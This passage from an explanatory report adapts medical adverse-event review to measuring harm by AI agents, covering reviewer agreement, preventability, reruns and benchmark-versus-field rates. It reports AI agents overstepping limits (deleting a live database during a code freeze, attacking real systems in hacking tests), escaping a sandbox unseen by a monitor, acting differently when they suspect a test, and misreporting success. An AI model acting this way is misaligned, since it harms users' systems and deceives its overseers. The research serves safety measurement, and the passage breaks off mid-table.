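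5. **Regrade a fixed set of reference logs in every period.** The team mixes these logs with the new ones so that reviewers can't tell them apart.
6. **Correct the rate for known errors.** The adjudicated logs give estimates of the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, which the team can use in the Rogan-Gladen correction if harm is common enough. It should estimate the errors separately for each agent.

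The subsample for double review should contain plenty of sessions with a trigger. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, a random 200 would contain only two or three harms, far too few to measure agreement about harm. A random 200 of the sessions with a trigger would contain about 40. The second reviewer should also read some sessions without a trigger, to look for harms the first reviewer missed. The study should report agreement for the two groups separately, because a combined figure would depend on how many sessions of each kind the team chose.

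The company can detect changes in the reviewers' standards by having them review the same reference logs again. Suppose they find harm in 60 of 300 logs in January and in 72 of the same 300 in July. The reviewers have become about 20 percent more likely to find harm. If the harm rate for new sessions rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent over the same months, there is no good evidence that the agents got worse. The company should keep the reference logs private, since a model trained on them and their verdicts might repeat the verdicts without assessing the logs.

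Even perfect agreement doesn't prove the reviewers are right. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no study that had tested these review methods against independent evidence, such as autopsies or direct observation of care. Researchers who study agents can often get such evidence more easily. A backup can show whether a file disappeared, a payment record can show whether customers paid twice, and the user can explain whether the loss mattered. Checking even a few dozen sessions this way could reveal mistakes that all the reviewers share.

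## Whether a harm was preventable

Backups and payment records can confirm that a harm occurred, but no record shows what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the harm was preventable. Hospital reviewers do this routinely. In the 2023 Massachusetts study, physicians judged 23 percent of adverse events preventable.

### The scale, the cut-off and the standard

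Many reviewers use a six-point scale from the Harvard study. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) quote a typical version in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide to reporting such research.

| Score | Evidence that the event was preventable | Usually counted as preventable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virtually none | No |
| 2 | Slight to modest | No |
| 3 | Less than 50-50, but a close call | No |
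| 4 | More than 50-50, but a close call | Yes |
| 5 | Strong | Yes |
| 6 | Virtually certain | Yes |

The usual cut-off falls between two close calls, so a small change of mind can move an event in or out of the count.

The scale doesn't specify what standard of care the reviewer should compare the patient's care against. *Design of a retrospective patient record study* (Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues, 2007) describes a plan for a national Dutch study that used accepted practice as the standard, meaning what one can currently expect of the average practitioner or system. In one example, a woman's heart stopped because of an allergic reaction to the dye used in a heart scan. The event was classified as not preventable because she had no known history of such reactions. In another, a woman died of a blood clot ten days after a gallbladder operation. This event was classified as highly preventable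 because her record contained no sign of treatment to prevent clots.

A stricter standard compares the care given with the best possible care. Under that standard, a reviewer of the first case might ask whether a different scan could have avoided the dye. Griffey and colleagues want researchers to state whether "preventable" means preventable in theory, under ideal conditions, or in the circumstances the staff actually faced.

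Researchers have defined preventable harm in many other ways. *What is preventable harm in healthcare?* (Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues, 2012) sorted 132 definitions into seven types. The most common type, with 44 percent of the definitions, required a cause that someone could identify and change. Another 16 percent counted a harm as preventable if staff had not followed a guideline, and 6 percent counted all harm as preventable.

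Such different definitions probably help explain why published estimates of the preventable share range from 6 to 83 percent, according to earlier reviews that Eggenschwiler and colleagues cite. In their own set of trigger-tool studies, the range was 7 to 93 percent. The pooled figure was 63 percent, but they calculated that another similar study could find anything from 17 to 93 percent. A company that announced 30 percent of its agents' harms were preventable would therefore tell the public very little unless it also explained its standard for preventability.

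### When the same committee judges twice

*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a hospital committee in Maastricht would repeat its own judgements. The committee reviews the records of patients who died in the hospital. One specialist studies each record and presents it to at least three colleagues, and they decide together. The researchers randomly selected 50 records the committee had judged between 2013 and 2015 and asked it to judge them again without access to the earlier results.

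The committee reviewed the same records twice. It found 25 adverse events the first time and 28 the second, and identified 22 of these events both times. Kappa for the presence of an adverse event was 0.64. But the committee judged 17 of the first 25 events potentially preventable and only 11 of the second 28, so the preventable share fell from 68 to 39 percent.

The committee judged the preventability of 23 events twice, with a kappa of 0.32. It called ten events preventable both times and five not preventable both times. It changed its judgment on the other eight, seven of them from preventable to not preventable.

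Agreement on preventability seemed to depend heavily on who presented the case. Kappa was 0.64 when the same specialist presented it both times and 0.03, barely better than chance, when a different one did. The paper reports 57 percent agreement for the same specialist, which must be a mistake, because kappa can't be higher than percent agreement. The other published figures imply that the verdicts matched for 10 of 12 events with the same specialist and 5 of 11 with a different one. These samples are too small to measure the difference precisely.

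Klein and colleagues suspect that the lack of a clear definition caused the disagreement. The committee had to decide whether, looking back, "certain measures" could have prevented the event. That wording doesn't specify whether anyone could have expected the staff to take those measures. A better definition may reduce the disagreement without eliminating it, because Zegers and colleagues had also found moderate to poor agreement in a pilot study for their Dutch research, which followed earlier studies with an explicit standard.

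### Counting preventable deaths

The best-known dispute about preventability concerns deaths. In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated, based partly on the Harvard study, that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. Two years later, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of what doctors mean when they call a death preventable. They used 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). The sample excluded patients admitted only for comfort care. Reviewers rated each death on a five-point scale and estimated the percentage chance that optimal care would have prevented it.

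*New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (Patient Safety Alert, 2001) reports that the reviewers rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. After allowing for disagreement between reviewers and for how long the patients would have lived anyway, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived another three months in good condition with optimal care.

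Disagreement among reviewers can distort a study's estimate of preventable deaths. Suppose ten doctors review the same 100 deaths. For each death, nine think it was probably not preventable and one thinks it probably was, and the dissenter varies from death to death. A study that used one reviewer per death would report that about 10 percent were preventable, even though nine of the ten doctors would disagree about each of those deaths.

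*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) found this effect in a reanalysis of the American reviews alongside 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. Only about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. The rest came from some reviewers being stricter than others and from inconsistency between individual reviews. When the researchers removed this noise, less than 1 percent of deaths remained above the 50 percent line.

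More reviews per case would help, but a reliable verdict needs a lot of them. If one review has a reliability of r, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, it takes the average of 12 reviews to reach 0.8. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and calculated that, at a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before it could confidently change its procedures or punish anyone. Few companies would have that many engineers review one agent log.

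The 50 percent cut-off can also miss preventable harm. If 100 patients each had a 12 percent chance of surviving with better care, about 12 would have lived, but a study using this cut-off would count no preventable deaths. The average estimate in the American reviews was 12.4 percent. But Manaseki-Holland and colleagues warn against turning such estimates into a number of lives, because nobody has shown that doctors' percentages match real probabilities. The ratings may only rank cases roughly.

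In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001), Lucian Leape, who worked on both the Harvard study and the Institute of Medicine's report, rejected the use of prognosis. He argued that an error matters just as much if the patient was going to die soon, and that investigators study accidents to protect the next patient. He also pointed out that 6 percent of 111 deaths is only seven patients, all of them veterans, and that this figure was close to the Harvard study's 8 percent.

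Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A patient's prognosis affects how much the patient lost, but not whether someone should fix the cause. Similarly, if an agent deletes a database that its owner was going to shut down the next day, a reviewer should grade the loss as low. Someone should still add the missing safeguard, because without it an agent could delete a more valuable database next time.

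### Hindsight bias

Reviewers already know the outcome of a case, which can bias their judgment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, once an outcome is known, that it was always likely (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*). Reviewers can also show the closely related outcome bias, judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

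*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a 2023 test of outcome bias in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands each read six cases with an ambiguous diagnosis. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave either a good or a bad outcome. The supervisors gave the trainee's decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A mark of 5 or less was a fail.

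Hindsight can also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. If they all know the patient died of a blood clot, they may all think somebody should have foreseen it. Nabhan and colleagues consider hindsight bias the main threat to the most common definition of preventable harm, and they think the bias has inflated the agreement that studies report.

A partial remedy, proposed here, is for researchers to cut each agent log off just before the harmful action, mix these logs with similar ones that ended well, and ask engineers how likely the next action is to cause damage. In the user pool case, the engineers would see the log up to the configuration change. If most of them failed to foresee that the cloud service would replace the pool, it would be unfair to call the loss obvious. A safeguard that doesn't depend on foresight, such as an automatic backup, might still have prevented it.

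### Dropping the judgement or keeping it

Classen and colleagues did not judge preventability in their comparison of three methods, partly because they believed that all adverse events may ultimately be preventable. An infection that seems unavoidable today may be avoidable with a future invention. If the definition of preventable harm expands as medicine improves, a hospital's count of preventable harms could rise while its patients become safer, a problem that counting all harms avoids.

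Manaseki-Holland and colleagues (2016) would also drop the judgement, but would replace it with a rating of the quality of care. Such ratings can't give a count of preventable deaths, but enough of them could show which hospitals are providing worse care than others.

The judgement is worth keeping mainly because it helps people decide what to fix. Griffey and colleagues note that it can identify harms that better systems or practices would avoid. Nabhan and colleagues add that many clinicians are dismayed by talk of eliminating all harm but more willing to discuss harm they can prevent. Despite their disappointing results, Klein and colleagues still think that reviewers should give staff feedback on preventable events.

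For agents, a reasonable compromise is to count all harms in the main harm rate and use preventability only to choose between repairs. Reviewers would then judge whether a particular measure, such as a confirmation step before every deletion, would probably have stopped the harm, rather than whether the harm was preventable in general.

### Preventable by whom

Several parties can usually prevent the same harm. The developer trains the model, another company may build it into a product and deploy it, and the user gives it a task and some permissions. In the Replit case, where an agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a reviewer might consider the following measures.

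| Party | Measure that might have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to treat a code freeze as a strict limit |
| Company that deployed the agent | Block access to the live database during a freeze |
| User | Let the agent work only on a copy of the data |

The parties may disagree about who was at fault. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-hour disruption of an Amazon cloud service. According to press reports, engineers had allowed the company's coding agent, Kiro, to delete and recreate part of the system. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Both accounts could be true, since tighter access controls might have stopped an agent that had made a bad choice.

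A study could record separately whether each party could have prevented the harm, using a stated standard such as "a measure that was available at the time and that a careful company or user would have taken". Without a standard, every harm would count as preventable by the user, who could have chosen not to use an agent. Some harms will be preventable by more than one party. Of 100 harms, perhaps the developer could have prevented 30, the deploying company 70 and the user 50. These numbers add up to more than 100, so they can't be read as shares of the blame.

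Whether the harm in the invented web shop was preventable depends on the standard. The agent tested the update and got approval before it charged forty customers twice, so ordinary careful practice would not have prevented the harm. The best possible practice would have, because the shop could have tried the update on one customer first and checked the payment.

### The claim that 40 of 52 incidents were preventable

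In August 2026, Ng and colleagues published the most direct attempt to estimate the preventable share for AI systems. They surveyed 52 public incidents between March 2016 and January 2026, involving chatbots and other language models as well as agents, and asked whether safeguards in the software around the model could have stopped each one. These safeguards include permission checks, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach).

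They coded 40 of the 52 incidents (77 percent) as fully preventable by a working safeguard and 11 as partly preventable. The remaining incident involved CICERO, a game-playing system from Meta, whose failure they attributed mainly to the model's goals.

The result is good evidence that safeguards outside the model deserve attention, but 77 percent is not an estimate of the share of agent harms that companies could prevent, because the incidents are not a random sample. An agent that deletes a live database during a freeze makes the news partly because the missing safeguard is so obvious. Harms that happen despite sensible precautions, like the web shop's double charges, are less likely to become public, so they could be a much larger share of all harms than of the incidents surveyed.

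The coders also knew how every incident ended. Designing a filter for an attack after reading a description of it is much easier than having the right filter running beforehand. The coders assumed, too, that the safeguard would work. If real safeguards had an 80 percent chance of stopping each of the 40 incidents, they would prevent about 32 of the 52, or 62 percent. The main text gives no figure for agreement between coders. Such a figure would be useful because the Maastricht committee changed its mind so often.

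Finally, the survey doesn't count the side effects of safeguards. Suppose a confirmation step interrupts 5 percent of a million sessions for a minute each, or about 830 hours in total. If the step prevents 100 harms, preventing each one takes about eight hours of users' time. That is worthwhile to protect a customer database, but not a file that takes fifteen minutes to restore. Frequent interruptions may also teach people to click "yes" without reading.

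Ng and colleagues present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what caused each incident. They published their coding decisions, so other researchers can apply a different standard to the same incidents.

### Rerunning a session with and without a safeguard

A hospital can't send a patient back to Monday morning and try a different treatment. With an agent, researchers can come close to this if they have a complete log and a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the files, databases and settings as they were before the harm. Ng and colleagues recommend logs that people can replay, and mention checking a database change against a snapshot. The following procedure is a proposal for using such records to judge preventability:

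1. Restore the snapshot in an isolated copy of the system, where the agent can't affect anything real.
2. Give the same version of the model the same instructions and the log up to a chosen point before the harm. Let it continue, and repeat this many times, because a model may act differently each time.
3. Do the same number of reruns with the safeguard in place.
4. Have reviewers judge the final state of each copy without knowing whether the safeguard was there.

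Suppose an agent deleted a customer database, and researchers want to know whether a confirmation step would have prevented it.

| | Without confirmation step | With confirmation step |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | 20 | 20 |
| Reruns with harm | 15 | 4 |
| Share with harm | 75% | 20% |

The share of harm that the step prevents is

1 − (share with harm with the step ÷ share with harm without it) = 1 − 20 ÷ 75 = 73 percent

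The step prevents about 11 of every 15 harms, or 73 percent. This is above the 50-50 cut-off, which gives the six-point scale a firmer basis. But with only 20 reruns of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 89 percent, so the true value could be below the cut-off. With 200 reruns of each kind and the same shares, the interval would be about 64 to 80 percent.

The reruns without the safeguard are essential because researchers chose this session for its bad outcome, and some of the harm may have been bad luck. For example, the agent might delete the database in 5 of 20 reruns without the safeguard and in 4 of 20 with it. Someone who ran only the second group would see 16 harmless reruns and conclude that the safeguard prevented 80 percent of the harm. Comparing the two groups shows a reduction of only 20 percent, from 5 deletions to 4, and with so few reruns that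 difference could be due to chance.

Researchers can also use reruns to measure the side effects that Ng and colleagues left out. They could take a few hundred sessions that ended well, rerun them with the confirmation step, and count how often the step interrupts the user or stops the agent from finishing legitimate work.

The result depends on where researchers restart the session. The agent may repeat the deletion nearly every time if they restart one step before it, but may take another route and never access the database if they restart from the user's first message. The study should set a rule in advance, such as restarting from the user's last message before the harm, because otherwise researchers will choose the starting point knowing the outcome, which reintroduces hindsight bias.

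Replacing the user is a bigger problem, because a program or a volunteer has to answer the confirmation request in a rerun. Suppose all 11 prevented harms depended on this stand-in refusing the deletion. If the real user would have approved 4 of those deletions without reading the request, the confirmation step would have prevented only 7 of 15 harms, or 47 percent, which is below the cut-off. The user's later messages in the log are also of little use once the agent acts differently, because they respond to actions it did not take in the rerun.

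Researchers also have to imitate outside services such as payment systems, and an agent may behave differently with simulated tools. The original model may no longer be available. Rerunning the session with its successor shows whether the safeguard would help now, but not whether it would have prevented the original harm. Many sessions will have no snapshot. In a check of 12 public agent systems and test environments, Ng and colleagues found that 9 fully recorded changes to files and only 7 kept fully structured logs. Even with a complete list of changes, researchers can't restore a database if nobody saved its original contents.

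## Why benchmark rates and field rates differ

Rerunning a session shows how an agent behaves in a situation that has already ended badly, while a benchmark is a set of test tasks that developers can run before anything has gone wrong. Benchmarks often use simulated tools and check the result automatically. A benchmark rate can easily be 25 times the field rate even when the agent behaves the same way in both, and some differences between tests and real work can instead make the benchmark rate lower than the field rate.

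### What benchmarks do well

A benchmark can put an agent in dangerous situations that it would rarely meet in the field. Suppose one session in 10,000 gives an agent the chance to delete a live database. A benchmark with 500 such tasks provides as many chances as five million real sessions, and it uses only copies of databases. Developers can give two agents the same tasks and repeat the test after every change. They also know the right outcome for each task, whereas someone reviewing a real log often has to guess what the user wanted.

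A test can cause real harm if its environment is not closed. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

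Six differences between benchmarks and real use can pull the two rates apart.

| Cause | Effect on the benchmark rate, compared with the field rate |
|---|---|
| Case mix | Too high if the benchmark has a larger share of hazardous tasks, too low if it has a smaller one |
| Missing kinds of failure | Too low as an estimate of all harm |
| Models that suspect a test | Unknown, with evidence in both directions |
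| Unrealistic tools | Unknown, with evidence in both directions |
| No human rescue | Too high |
| Different detection methods | Usually too high, because field studies miss more harms |

### Case mix

Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of hazardous ones. Half the tasks in a benchmark are hazardous, but only 1 percent of tasks in the field are.

- Benchmark rate = 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%
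- Field rate = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%, or about 0.2%

Case mix can also reverse which agent looks safer. In the next table, agent B is much safer than agent A on hazardous tasks but slightly worse on routine ones.

| Tasks with harm | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Hazardous tasks | 10% | 4% |
| Benchmark (half hazardous) | 5.05% | 2.15% |
| Field (1% hazardous) | 0.20% | 0.34% |

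A company that chose B because of its benchmark result would have about 70 percent more harm than if it had chosen A, unless the company's work was unusually hazardous.

Data on chatbots show how large the gap can be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced content that the company forbids, both in ordinary use and in response to "challenging prompts", which OpenAI took from real conversations because they had made earlier models misbehave.

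| Forbidden content | Challenging prompts | Ordinary use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | About 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | About 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | About 60 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | – |

No single factor converts the test rates into field rates. Violence was more than twice as common as sexual content in the test, but sexual content was eight times as common as violence in ordinary use. Two categories had no failures in the test but had some in the field.

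### Direct standardization

Epidemiologists compare death rates in towns with older and younger populations by calculating what each town's rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. This method, direct standardization, also works for benchmarks. Researchers divide the tasks into groups, measure the rate of harm in each group, and weight each rate by the group's share of real work:

standardized rate = sum over all groups of (share of field tasks × rate of harm in the benchmark)

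For agent A, this turns the benchmark's 5.05 percent into the correct field rate of 0.2 percent.

Kumar and colleagues tried the method on the Agent Incident Registry, in which realised harm is far more common among records of fully autonomous agents than among those of assistants. They gave each level of autonomy the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations, which removed most of the apparent effect of autonomy. Across all 487 records, the shares with realised harm became 42 percent for assistants, 41 percent for agents that need approval, 34 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 45 percent for fully autonomous ones. They don't treat these as corrected estimates, because the mix comes from published incidents and some of the groups contain only one or two records.

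Small groups are a problem for benchmarks too. If a benchmark has 500 routine tasks and the agent causes harm in 0.1 percent of such tasks, the benchmark will most likely record no harm. The 95 percent upper limit on the harm rate for routine tasks would then be about 0.6 percent, so the standardized field rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, even if the rate for hazardous tasks were known exactly. Routine tasks make up 99 percent of tasks in the field, but benchmark designers have little reason to include thousands of them.

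The company also has to know its own case mix. If 2 percent of field tasks are hazardous instead of 1 percent, the field rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. A reviewer could estimate the hazardous share from a random sample of logs, but would have to define "hazardous" the same way the benchmark's designers did.

Standardization can't correct a benchmark rate that is wrong within a group of tasks, even if the weights are perfect. If an agent deletes files in 10 percent of hazardous test tasks but in 3 percent of similar real tasks, the field estimate will still use the 10 percent rate for those tasks. Standardization also can't supply a rate for a kind of work that the benchmark leaves out.

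### Failures that no task covers

Kumar and colleagues checked what the well-known benchmark InjecAgent leaves out. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a tool's response, a form of attack called indirect prompt injection. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might ask for with each of 62 attacks.

Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to the 12 attack surfaces in their registry, meaning the kinds of system through which something can go wrong. The cases cover only three of the 12, with 434 resembling the work of an office assistant, 434 that of a browser agent and 186 that of a coding agent. The other nine include multi-agent systems, stored memories and plug-ins. An attacker starts all 1,054 cases, but the registry also contains 92 failures with no attacker.

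InjecAgent is designed to test one kind of attack, so these omissions don't make it a bad benchmark. But an agent with a perfect score could still delete a live database during a code freeze, as the Replit agent did with no attacker involved. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, wouldn't cover that failure either. The audit can't show how much harm such benchmarks miss, because the registry has no denominators.

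Developers' tests also miss kinds of failure they haven't seen before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained to work for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the tests before release had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from these incidents and reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This suggests that a benchmark can be a good guide to whether an agent is improving, at least for failures already found in the field.

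Leaving out a kind of failure always lowers a benchmark's estimate of total harm. The estimate may still be far too high, because a benchmark made up only of attacks contains many more of them than ordinary users encounter.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

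Counting only what models write can greatly understate how often they recognize tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The previous model was slightly worse at identifying tests but disclosed its awareness in 11 percent of interactions.

Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked such signs to a specific choice by Mythos in 43 percent of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the Mythos results and reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse,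 or by how much.

The direction matters because

test rate = share of tests suspected × rate of harm when suspicious + share not suspected × rate of harm when not suspicious

Suppose a model causes harm in 2 percent of the tasks it believes are real, and suspects a test in 96 percent of benchmark tasks. If suspicion lowers the rate of harm to 0.5 percent, the benchmark rate is 0.56 percent, less than a third of the field rate. If suspicion raises it to 4 percent, perhaps because the model concludes that nobody can get hurt, the benchmark rate is 3.92 percent, almost twice the field rate.

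A small experiment supports the worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in a test environment designed to tempt it. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate from 34 to 7 percent. With the same line, the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment, but the difference between the two models is a reason to repeat such checks for every release.

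OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests of long agent tasks with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. All six made the right choice less often in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

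Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often named a wrong purpose. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might work around a restriction that it would respect in an employee's project.

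Some serious incidents also suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases where Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

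After the AISI incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behaviour, and the paper advises testers not to dismiss a harmful act on the grounds that the model thought it was unreal.

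On this evidence, no general rule can correct a benchmark for test awareness, because the effect seems to depend on the model and on what the model infers the test is about. Developers can measure part of the effect by running the same tasks with and without cues that reveal a test, but they can't easily remove every cue.

### Tools, rescue and detection

Benchmark tools often work more smoothly than real ones. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a benchmark whose simulated tools never fail could produce too low a rate of misbehaviour. But a badly built environment can provoke behaviour that a working one would not. AISI describes a hacking test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, though it did no damage.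 If a benchmark contained many such tasks, its rate of cheating would probably be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

The absence of users has a clearer effect, because in many benchmarks nobody can intervene. If an agent takes hazardous actions in 5 percent of benchmark tasks, and users and safeguards in the field would stop 95 percent of those actions, the same tasks would lead to harm in 0.25 percent of cases in the field.

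Benchmarks also make harm easier to detect. An automatic check can compare a simulated database with the correct version and find every missing row. Field researchers depend on complaints, reviewers or models that read logs, all of which miss some harms, so the benchmark will usually show a higher rate for the same behaviour. The field rate can be higher when reviewers notice damage that nobody wrote a check for.

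Even in studies of real use, rates can differ by a factor of almost ten because the studies count different things. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 episodes of misreporting per 100 sessions, many of them minor. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 wrongly claimed to have completed a task in 0.26 percent of its responses in ChatGPT conversations. A benchmark result near any one of these figures would be far from the other two, so developers have to decide which field rate they want to predict.

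Detection is becoming harder as models improve. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, describes a test in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

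That 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Including them lowers the rate to about 16 percent. Neither figure is a field rate, because AISI asked the model to escape and tested a version with its safeguards off.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid several of these problems at once by testing new models on old conversations. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation:

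1. They draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the current model's answer and everything after it, and have the new model write an answer instead.
3. An automatic audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions labels each answer for known kinds. The share of answers with each label is the forecast for the new model.
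5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers, and the team compares the rates with the forecasts.

Because the messages come from ordinary use, the case mix is close to the mix in the field. Using the same grader before and after release also removes most differences in detection, although both rates will be wrong if the grader makes mistakes.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, including hate, help with violent crime, invented facts and lying about tool use. The main study covered chats rather than agent sessions, and only one new answer per conversation. It also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

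For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. One used the challenging prompts, which exist for only nine categories, all forbidden content. The other predicted that each rate would match the previous model's.

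| Question | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Did it predict the direction of change, where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold? (three releases) | 12 of 13 | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Did it predict the direction of change, however small? (three releases) | 20 of 27 | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Which forecast was closer for GPT-5.4? | 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
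| Which forecast was closer for GPT-5.4? | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |

The score of 12 of 13 is impressive but needs qualification. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where those prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10, against 7 of 10 for the challenging prompts. The researchers also selected the cases by how much the rates turned out to change, which a developer doesn't know before release.

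Deployment simulation was closer than the forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. Many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

The forecasts were usually roughly right. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true number were 10 cases per 100,000 messages, an error of that size would mean forecasting 15 or about 7. The next table shows three of the categories in which the simulation and the forecast of no change differed most.

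| Cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 | Simulation | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 11 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate. A company that relied on the forecast would have thought it had solved a problem that was getting worse.

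### Where the forecasts went wrong

The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations and from GPT-5.2's to find the source of the errors. If the replay of its own conversations gives a different rate than real use did, the simulated environment must be the cause, since the model and the users' messages are the same. If the two replays differ, the cause is a change in what users ask.

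The largest errors, including the 21-fold one, came mainly from the environment. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that they generated the answers with different software from what real users get, and they have since changed this. Tools can also cause errors, because a web search today may return different results from the same search last month.

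Changes in use affected the forecasts less, but they show that a model's field rate can change while the model stays the same. Rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions during those weeks.

The models did not identify the replays as tests. Williams and colleagues measured three signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2, again in replays of its own conversations.

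| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Two groups of alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
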